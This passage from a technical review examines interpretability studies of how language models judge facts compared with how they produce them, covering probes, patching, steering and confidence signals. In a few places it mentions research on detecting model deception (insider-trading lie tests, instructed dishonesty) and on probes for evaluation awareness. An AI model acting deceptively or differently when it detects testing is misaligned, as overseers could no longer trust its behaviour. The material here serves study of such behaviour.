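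For factual verdicts, this would mean keeping only the circuit for cloze recall and checking whether the model can still judge claims about the same facts. Some parts that produce "true" or "false" would also have to stay, since a recall circuit need not contain them. If the model could still judge the claims, the recall circuit would be sufficient for the verdicts, though the full model might still produce them another way.

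### Patching between a yes/no question and its open form

A limited search found no study that copies internal states between a yes/no question and an open question about the same fact. In the closest experiment, Jang and colleagues copied states between two open prompts, which restored the right capital even when the states came from prompts about other countries. A successful transfer between a yes/no question and an open one would therefore need to be compared with transfers from questions about other facts before it counted as evidence of a shared answer.

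The most informative transfer may be from the validator to the generator. A researcher could ask "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", record the state at the last token in each layer, and copy one of them into the same layer while the model answers "What is the capital of France?" If the model then output "Canberra", the answer would have to depend on the copied state, because neither prompt contains that word.

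However, the copied state might carry only "Australia" and leave the remaining layers to look up the capital. States copied from "Is Australia larger than Austria?" would control for this. If they produced "Canberra" just as often, there would be no sign that the question about Sydney had retrieved the capital. If only states from the Sydney question produced "Canberra", that would be good evidence that the model retrieves the right answer while judging a wrong one. To show that its "No" depends on the retrieved answer, the researcher would still have to change that answer within the yes/no question and check whether the verdict changed accordingly.

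## Probes for truth in judged statements and in generated answers

Copying internal states between a yes/no question and its open form would directly test whether the two share retrieval. Researchers have more often used an easier method, fitting a linear probe to a model's internal states while it reads true and false statements and then applying it to answers the model has generated. If the probe still separates right from wrong, the two situations share some signal. It is harder to establish whether that signal is related to how the model retrieves the fact.

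### Fitting a direction and testing it elsewhere

Take the statements "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". At a chosen layer, the state at the last token is a vector h. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average state μ of their training statements and calculate

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector w until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. The result is the *truth direction* for that layer. A simpler method sets w to the average state of the true statements minus the average state of the false ones.

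To test transfer, researchers keep w fixed and apply it to states from another kind of text. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Like the K of Gekhman and colleagues, it ignores where the cutoff lies. Researchers can also fit a separate direction in each setting and compare the two by their angle:

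cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| · |w₂|).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the two are perpendicular (orthogonal).

Much of this work starts from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that true and false statements separate along a line in a model's internal states, and that a direction found with one set of statements often works on others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed the answer tokens in text that models had generated themselves. They reported that the internal states sometimes indicate the right answer when the model writes a wrong one. But their probes often failed to transfer between tasks, which raised doubts that models have a single signal for truth.

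### From plain statements to the model's own answers

The best evidence for a shared signal comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B as it read simple statements on six topics, such as chemical symbols and the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained on statements about animals reached an AUROC of 1.0 on unseen statements about animals. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the scores were between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes alone did not create the separation.

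Bao and colleagues then applied probes trained on all six topics to trivia questions. The model generated 20 answers to each question, and 55.29% of them were right. The researchers kept the 80.26% that their best probe gave a probability above 0.5, and 64.06% of those were right.

These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. Only about 20% of the answers it rejected were right, so some signal carries over from statements to answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on plain statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself.

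The researchers compare the trivia probe with chance, but not with the probability the model assigned to each answer. A model's more probable answers are usually more often right, so a direction that measured this probability would also filter out some errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked candidate answers better than output probabilities did. However, they trained it on question-answer pairs, not separate statements.

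The position of the probe limits what the trivia result can show about generation. Bao and colleagues probe the model's state at the last token of the answer. That state depends only on the tokens so far, so it is the same whether the model wrote "Sydney" or a researcher inserted it.

A probe at the end of an answer tests how the model processes a finished answer, even if the model wrote it. To generate an answer, the model has to retrieve some information earlier, at the last token before the answer, where it chooses the first word. A probe at that position would be more informative about whether judging and generating use the same retrieval.

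### What the text gives away without the model

A probe may also succeed because the text itself reveals the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from each statement, with no language model involved. The accuracy of the best such classifier is the *floor*, and a probe has to exceed it to show that the model contributes anything. The share of the remaining distance that the probe covers is

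(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

Garg applied this to the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. For statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.99 on unseen examples from the same dataset. This is understandable because a statement that begins with a large number is more likely to be true. A probe's success within this dataset is therefore weak evidence of an internal truth signal.

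Classifiers that use only the text are harder to transfer to another dataset. The table compares their accuracy with that of the probes that Marks and Tegmark applied to two Llama-2 models. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
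| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probes close 94% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Clues about numbers can't be used to work out what a Spanish word means, so the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement must have something in common. In the last row, the text classifier gets everything wrong because the clue it learned now indicates the opposite label, and the 13B probe makes almost the same mistake. Garg's baselines cover only statements, not generated answers, which contain other clues.

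*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found such clues when small models wrote conclusions to logical premises. The researchers trained a probe on the models' internal states and a second classifier on ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier using visible features scored 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, while the probe scored 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two kinds of information did not help.

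This happened because these models often failed visibly, by writing fragments or half a conclusion. The grading method also mattered. When the researchers graded by matching keywords, the probe did nearly as well as the visible features (0.856 and 0.870). Keyword matches depend partly on what an answer looks like, so such labels can make a probe seem to detect correctness when it detects appearance.

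Villuri and colleagues also probed internal states at the position before the answer. Four measures of a problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new problems better than any of these probes. A probe has to beat a measure of difficulty before its score counts as evidence that the model has retrieved something, though this result doesn't show that the states carry no information about the coming answer.

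A one-word trivia answer has fewer visible clues to whether it is correct than a written conclusion does, since "Sydney" looks as complete as "Canberra". The logic results therefore don't explain away Bao and colleagues' results, but the trivia experiment needs similar baselines.

### A match before a truth value

Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe direction at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on unseen plain statements from layer 4 of 32 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. For example, the probe scored the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as if it were false. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

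Garg found that wording alone predicts the truth of these plain city statements no better than chance, so the early signal must depend on something the model has learned. This counts against the suggestion by Poulis and colleagues that the early probes may capture surface features. A better description is that the early direction reflects whether the city and the country belong together, and that the model accounts for "not" later.

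An association check needs this kind of signal. Layer 4 also seems early for the model to have extracted "France" as an answer, since Geva and colleagues saw extraction in the upper layers of older models. This weakly favours an association check over retrieve-and-compare for these statements. Poulis and colleagues did not measure when Llama could name the country itself, and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the match to reach a verdict.

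The choice of layer may also explain why some probes fail to transfer to negated statements. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of their six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the improvement to the models' greater ability. But they probed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the early match signal and the later truth signal about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Probing a deeper layer might have removed the failures on the other two topics in Llama-3.1-8B.

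For equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, the truth signal appears in later layers than it does for statements about cities. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which probes could decode the correct sum only in the higher layers of some models.

### Asking for a verdict changes the direction

In their main comparison, Poulis and colleagues gave the model each statement in two forms, once on its own and once between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the directions fitted to the two forms were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on the bare statements also did much worse at some layers when applied to the model's states for the question form.

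The controls suggest that a request to judge was not enough by itself to change the truth direction, and that the cue to reply also mattered. When the researchers kept the question but removed the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept the word but replaced the final colon with a full stop, the direction still changed.

Prompts that began with "Read the following sentence" or a line of nonsense, and still ended with "Answer:", also gave directions unlike those for bare statements, though the difference was smaller than for prompts that asked for a judgment. Part of the change likely occurs because the model has to prepare the next word in the state before a reply, but not in the state at the end of a sentence, and that part would belong to readout.

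The directions from different judging prompts were very similar, whether the prompt asked for "True" or "False" or for "Yes" or "No". Judging instructions also improved some transfers. For a probe trained on one-operation equations, adding an instruction raised the average AUROC on the simple city facts from 0.96 to 1.0. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak without an instruction and averaged 0.96 with one.

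A general signal for "yes" in the model's state before the reply could explain these results. The signal would be similar for sums and cities because both require the same verdict, even if the model reached each verdict in a different way. An open answer such as "Canberra" needs no such signal, so a probe that relied on it could fail on generated answers even if the model had retrieved the same fact. This explanation is a conjecture because Poulis and colleagues did not test generated answers or examine the models' outputs.

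*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports another effect of prompt wording, on directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's states reflect that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs gives a direction, the average state with one introduction minus the average state with the other. Directions from the same pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 across different tasks, but directions from different pairs had one of only 0.375, although all were meant to measure evaluation awareness.

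Noël points out that researchers build truth directions in the same way, but the parallel is loose. In the evaluation study, the two sides of each comparison have different introductions, so the direction reflects their wording. A truth probe compares true and false statements in the same prompt, so much of the prompt's contribution cancels out. The study is therefore a warning about method rather than evidence about truth. As with the open-to-open baseline, researchers have to compare the cosine between a reading prompt and a judging prompt with the cosine between two reading prompts.

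### Perpendicular directions can carry the same signal

Two probes can detect the same thing even when the cosine between them is zero or negative. Suppose a model's states have only two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second never varies. Subtracting the average state makes the second coordinate 0, so the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same verdict on every statement, even though their cosine of −0.8 makes them look nearly opposite.

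Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the cosine between its direction and that of a probe trained on empirical facts was close to zero. The model's states have 8,192 coordinates, but most of the variation in this data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between the probes along the remaining directions lower the cosine but hardly affect how they classify statements.

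Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the states vary:

cos_Σ = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / (√(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) · √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example with two coordinates, the second contributes nothing and the result is 1. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

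The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because cos_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data well, another probe whose scores closely track its scores will too. cos_Σ is a good measure of whether two probes agree, but it doesn't explain why they do.

The results of Poulis and colleagues also show that the ordinary cosine can be a misleading guide to transfer. For plain and negated city facts, the directions with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular, but transfer dropped sharply only at certain layers. For statements that require counting cities, the directions were more alike in the last layers, yet transfer was consistently poor.

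A probe's real failure to transfer between judged statements and generated answers would not prove separate retrieval either. A truth direction shows where the result of a check appears in the model's states, but not how the model reached that result. The model could retrieve Canberra as Australia's capital by the same steps in both tasks, then represent a match differently depending on whether it must next write "Yes" or start a new sentence.

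### General and specific directions side by side

Ying and colleagues' truthfulness spectrum hypothesis could explain both the successes and the failures. It holds that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain may combine these kinds of direction, so its failure in other domains does not show that the model lacks a general one.

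Their five main domains were definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They placed most statements in the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." Probes trained on any one domain worked well on the others. The probes also transferred to some tests in which the model itself generated deceptive replies, for example about insider trading. This adds to Bao and colleagues' evidence that a signal found with prepared statements can also be present in generated text.

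The same probes largely failed on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked each one again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. But the expert's opinion may have changed the model's own assessment of the question, in which case we should not expect a truth probe to mark the new answer as false.

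For the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements counted as lies because they broke that instruction. With the labels reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score close to 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction weakened or scrambled the signal. Asking the model to pretend, like asking it to judge, seems to change what a probe can read from the same statement.

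When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them, including the two difficult datasets. They regard this as evidence of a general direction, but the probe could also be a sum of specific ones. For example, if true and false statements differ only along the first coordinate, and right and wrong answers only along the second, then the probe (1, 1) works for both, although the two share no signal. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility in their discussion.

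To find more specific directions, they fitted a probe to all the domains, removed everything along its direction from the model's states, and repeated the process. The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and 1.00 on insider trading. After they removed several such directions, probes trained on one domain still classified that domain well but were near chance on the others. So some of the model's truth-related information is specific to a domain.

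The hypothesis fits the other findings, but it would also fit almost any other mixture of success and failure. A shared direction could explain the transfers in Garg's table and from statements to trivia answers, and specific directions could explain the change when a prompt asks for a verdict. A stricter test would train a probe on bare and judged statements together and then apply it, without further training, to the model's internal state just before it answers an open question about the same facts. If the probe worked, its success would be hard to attribute to a sum of specific signals, because it would not have been trained on any states from generation.

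### Whether the signal affects the answer

When a probe transfers between two settings, the information it reads is available in both, but the model may fail to use it in one or both. In the arithmetic experiments, probes could decode the correct sum from Qwen's activations while the model accepted a wrong one.

The verification experiments of Villuri and colleagues seem at first to show another case of a model not using knowledge it has. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were wrong, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe of the model's internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on kinds of proof the probe had not been trained on.

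But much of that information reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Every difference was on the "YES" side of the cutoff, so accuracy was only 50%. Moving the cutoff by one fixed amount, which the researchers chose using other kinds of proof, raised accuracy to 81.0%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the output scores reached an AUROC of 0.979 and the probe reached 0.989, so the probe added little.

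Part of this signal did not come from checking the logic. The probe scored 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them, evidently because some false conclusions looked implausible by themselves. When the researchers made a false conclusion by swapping the roles of the people or things in it, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. A surface check can therefore explain much of the overall score, but not the score on these swaps. The task supplies all the premises, so it provides little evidence about the retrieval of stored facts.

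To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the model's internal state along it, which is called *steering*. Bao and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's interventions, which made models treat true statements as false and false ones as true, as evidence that a truth direction can have a strong effect. Those interventions were on statements rather than generated answers. Bao and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues, and Villuri and colleagues did not steer along the directions they found.

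Ying and colleagues did, and they tested the effect on open questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of a truth direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Domain-specific directions produced an average change of +0.05, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction produced an average change of −0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. Their effect was largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and negligible when it preferred the wrong one.

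This is the closest these studies come to a causal link between judging and producing. Most of the directions came from prepared true and false statements, yet changing the states along them affected the probabilities of answers to open questions. But the effect is very small, and a random direction of the same length would be a useful comparison. The wrong answers came from other questions, so the test provides little evidence about close rivals such as Sydney and Canberra.

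The intervention also doesn't show when the effect occurs. Adding a constant to a layer's output affects every token, including those within the answer. The direction might lower the probability of a wrong name only after the model has processed the name's first few letters, which would be closer to judging an answer than to retrieving one. Steering only at the last token of the question and measuring only the first token of the answer would separate retrieval from judgment.

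## How a model judges an answer it has just given

People often ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" right after it answers. The model is then judging its own answer, and it can still attend to the internal states it computed while producing that answer. If the model said "Sydney", it could judge that answer using the same signals that led it to choose the word, or it could evaluate the finished answer anew.

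### Two accounts of confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence in people and animals. In a *first-order* account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate signal evaluates the answer once it is complete. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

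For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a model with only this signal can't detect its errors. If the model always outputs the most probable token, the signal favours the chosen answer by definition, so it can't indicate that another answer would be better. A second-order signal can favour Canberra even after the model has named Sydney as Australia's capital.

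This argument is slightly overstated. A model can reject its own answer without a second signal, as the earlier example of a 50% cutoff showed. Choosing the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable answer overall. Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.40, made up of 0.25 for "New York" and 0.15 for "New Orleans", while "Boston" has 0.35. The model produces "New York", although "Boston" is more probable by the same probabilities.

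A first-order model can therefore rate an answer as doubtful, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that it gave with the same probability. A better test is whether a model's verdicts depend on something other than the probability of its answers.

### A signal on the line after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each one and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, such as "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". Finally, they asked the model to give the correct answer.

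Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. When it judged them, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so about 82% of its judgments were correct. Its second answers were right 79.2% of the time.

The table shows how well different measures predicted whether the model would output "Y" or "N", scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor of the verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
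|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Best combination of such measures | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Linear probe at the line break, layer 30 | 0.986 | 0.958 |

Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicts which errors the model will detect. The state at the line break predicts this very well, even though the request to verify comes later in the prompt and can't have influenced that state. The probe's score also correlated at 0.91 with the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N". The network apparently computes most of its verdict before it processes the request.

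The probe gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.961 for all answers and 0.917 for wrong ones. It also worked, though less well, when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another.

The comparison with token probability is not entirely fair, because an average log-probability is a single number. The generator's full distribution also includes the next most likely answers and their probabilities. A first-order signal that used these might predict the verdicts better.

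### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the model uses the state at the line break, the researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model could then no longer tell which answer it was judging. They restored the original state at one position and layer at a time and measured

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

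where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On 1,000 questions, the replacement lowered Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Qwen's d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83, probably because the question alone shows how likely the model is to get it wrong. The table gives the highest d′ after restoring each state. For Gemma, it also gives the lowest d′ when the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only that state with an average.

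| State | Gemma, restored | Qwen, restored | Gemma, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | 1.19 (layer 10) | −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 (layer 30) | 1.25 (layer 15) | No clear change |
| Token after the line break | No recovery | No recovery | No clear change |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | 1.45 (layer 19) | 0.0 (layers 40–60) |

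Restoring the state at the line break recovered about three quarters of Gemma's lost sensitivity (d′). Replacing that state alone did not reduce sensitivity, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after replacing the answer token's state and 0.31 after replacing both. A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring the state there had no effect, so the model doesn't seem to use that information.

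The restored state comes from a run in which the model could read the answer, so it might carry only the answer, for later layers to judge, and no evaluation. The same group, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), ran a better test of this in an earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They took the state at the line break from a question on which Gemma had stated low confidence and put it into a run on a different question, on which Gemma had stated high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. The transplanted state must therefore carry some evaluation that applies across questions.

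That study also tested the colon just before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first token. Steering the state there, or replacing it with an average, did not change the stated confidence, but doing the same at the line break did. This is the best evidence against a simple first-order account. The researchers also report that restoring the colon's state had no effect, but that test could not have found one, because they had corrupted only the answer's tokens, which come after the colon and can't affect it.

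Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in a short prompt that asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the last position to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the last position to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. They conclude that the model computes its confidence while processing the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating. However, neither block changed most of the ratings, and the tokens between the line break and the last position could still attend to the question and answer, so the model may do some of the evaluation at those tokens.

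### Fit or fresh retrieval

In the verification study, Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a measure of how well the answer fits the question, and compare it to recognition in human memory. If they are right, the model would be doing an association check. But they did not test whether the correct answer is readable at the line break. A network that retrieved "Canberra" there and compared it with "Sydney" could produce the same signal.

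Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the replacements were right. The share was similar when it had accepted a wrong answer and then changed it anyway. If Gemma rejected answers by retrieving the right one and comparing the two, its replacements should be right more often after a rejection. An association check explains this pattern more easily, because the model can notice that Sydney fits poorly without retrieving Canberra. However, it may also have retrieved a second wrong answer and compared the first one with that.

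Kumaran and colleagues also found that, among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the other measures did no better than chance. They suggest that the evaluation uses information about what the correct answer should be. A signal this weak could also reflect how much information Gemma has about the topic.

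To rule that out, the researchers estimated the model's knowledge of each question from 20 sampled answers. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer would be right. But the other predictors already reached an AUROC of 0.915 in that analysis, compared with 0.475 for the 856 changed answers, so the analysis seems to include the many easy cases in which the model kept a right answer. The researchers also point out that the directions for the verdict and for this knowledge estimate are nearly perpendicular, but as with truth directions, that doesn't show that the two are independent.

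### Standing by an answer is not the same as being right

In Gemma 3, the probe score at the line break correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict that followed, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a similar difference in Gemma 4 31B. The model answered multiple-choice factual questions and later had to decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A probe just after the answer, before any mention of this choice, predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness at the same position reached only about 0.66.

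If a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above a cutoff, its confidence will predict its decisions better than it predicts whether the answers are correct. To look for a difference beyond this, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In four models tested without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision to commit or abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Part of a model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a tendency to commit to the answer that has little to do with whether it is right.

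Other measures of confidence diverge when the conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four of them as a user re-asked a question, agreed with the answer, or suggested a different one. The four measures were the model's stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, a linear probe trained on first answers, and the probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer.

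In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy did not, while the token probability often rose. The probability of "true" barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer, and it fell by an average of 0.85 when the user persuaded the model. The probe score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it can't be a measure of truth alone. The probe result replicated on new questions mainly in this model, and Tran did not intervene on any of the signals.

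These results complicate the two-account picture because a model's verdict on its answer, its stated confidence and a probe trained on correctness can each depend on different things. Evidence about one of them therefore doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### Signals that depend on the question and signals that don't

A model judging an answer it has just given could use both the question and the answer, or the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these cases in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They detected wrong answers by training linear probes on the models' internal states, and did not test the models' own verdicts.

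Their main test blocks attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" For a probe at layer k, they stopped all later positions from reading these words in layers 1 to k and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They call an answer *question-anchored* if the prediction flipped and *answer-anchored* if it didn't. The probe's probabilities shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had much less effect.

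A patching test replaced the key words in questions that the model had answered correctly with key words from another question, so that the answer no longer matched. The probe changed its prediction far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Replacing random words instead changed fewer predictions in both groups.

Lastly, Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed considerably for question-anchored answers but little for answer-anchored ones. They conclude that truthfulness signals arise in two distinct ways. The question-anchored group also had more correct answers and better-known subjects, from which they infer that a model relies on the answer text when it lacks the fact.

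A single route could also produce these two groups. Suppose that without the question, the probe classifies almost every answer as wrong. The predictions that flip would then be those that were originally "right", and those that stay the same would be the ones that were already "wrong". The first group would therefore contain more right answers and more familiar subjects. Swapping in another question's key words would also flip the first group's predictions, while the second group's would stay "wrong". Separating the answers by the probe's original prediction would test this explanation.

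Luo and colleagues also argue for two groups because they found two peaks, one near zero, when they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the probe's error. But this gradient is also close to zero whenever the probe is confidently right, no matter how much the probe depends on the question.

Training a separate probe for each group improved error detection. With Llama-3-8B on one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.887 for a single probe to 0.921, while a combination of two ordinary probes reached only 0.891. So the groups differ in a way that helps detect errors, whether or not they reflect separate routes.

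If the answer-anchored signal is real, it could come from a surface check, such as one for hesitant or generic wording. It could also come from facts stated in the answer, since these models often reply in full sentences. In the paper's example, the answer also mentions the South Carolina State House, which reveals most of the question. If the answer were only "Columbia", the signal couldn't show whether that was the right capital, because that depends on which state the question was about. The question-anchored signal could come from either retrieve-and-compare or an association check, since both need the question.

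The model may not use either signal much when it judges its own answers. When Luo and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its answers were true, the probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, while the single probe reached 0.70 to 0.89. This version of the model was not instruction-tuned, so it may be bad at answering such a prompt.

### A check that runs only when someone asks

A model seems to have largely formed its judgment of a trivia answer before it is asked for one. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a different process when they studied whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the beginning of its reply.

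After training as chat assistants, larger models make more concentrated predictions when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, even when no one asks them who wrote it. Part of this effect comes from an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was.

To test whether a model can detect that the start of its reply was inserted, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model finished the reply and then had to say whether someone had inserted the beginning. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the data that attention could read from the user's request with the corresponding data from "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite change could make the model label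 a reply it had written freely as prefilled.

The replacement worked even after the model had finished its reply, so the model must compare what it had planned to say with the actual reply while preparing its report. The researchers also split the effect of the replacement into the part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and the remainder. The remainder reproduced the full effect, while the part along those directions left the report unchanged. The explicit check therefore does not use the surprise signal behind the automatic reaction.

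The experiment shows that a model can react to its own text through one mechanism and answer a question about that text through another. However, it used only one model, and it doesn't show that judgments about facts work the same way.

### The same conversation or a new one

People often suggest asking in a fresh conversation to get a more independent verdict. Whether this helps depends on what changes in the text. Repeating the question and answer word for word recreates the model's internal states from when it wrote the answer. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this in the confidence study. A new conversation doesn't erase any other memory of how the model chose "Sydney", because the model has none.

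A fresh prompt usually rewords the question, drops the earlier discussion and any written reasoning, and moves the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's. Moving the answer may matter because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models' predictions are more concentrated in the assistant's turn. However, they did not measure how this affects the models' judgments of factual answers.

A fresh prompt can also trigger the retrieval that produced the answer again. The prompt in the verification study gives the question, then "Your answer:", then the candidate answer. At the colon, the model can prepare its own answer before it processes the candidate.

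In that study, Gemma always verified its answers in a new prompt, and it still accepted 68% of its errors. In a second experiment with 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues changed "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer", and Gemma accepted 59% of its errors. The new label may not explain the difference, because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

The second experiment also included wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were related but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted its own errors more often, which the researchers attribute to its having written them. But its own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas GPT-4o's wrong answers covered all the questions, including the many Gemma knew the answer to. A fairer comparison would use only the questions Gemma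 had missed.

Tran directly compared asking again in the same conversation with asking in a new one, but tested how the model produces answers, not how it judges them. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, asking again in the same conversation corrected two, and asking in a new one corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. Tran selected errors that the model had already repeated, which are the ones a new attempt is least likely to correct.

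A researcher could isolate the effect of context by asking a model to judge a fixed set of its own right and wrong answers in three settings: the original conversation, a copy that attributes the answer to the user, and a new prompt with only the question and the answer. If the model rejected more wrong answers in the new prompt but no more right ones, the earlier context would have been impairing its judgment. If it rejected more of both, the new prompt might only have made it more willing to reject answers in general.
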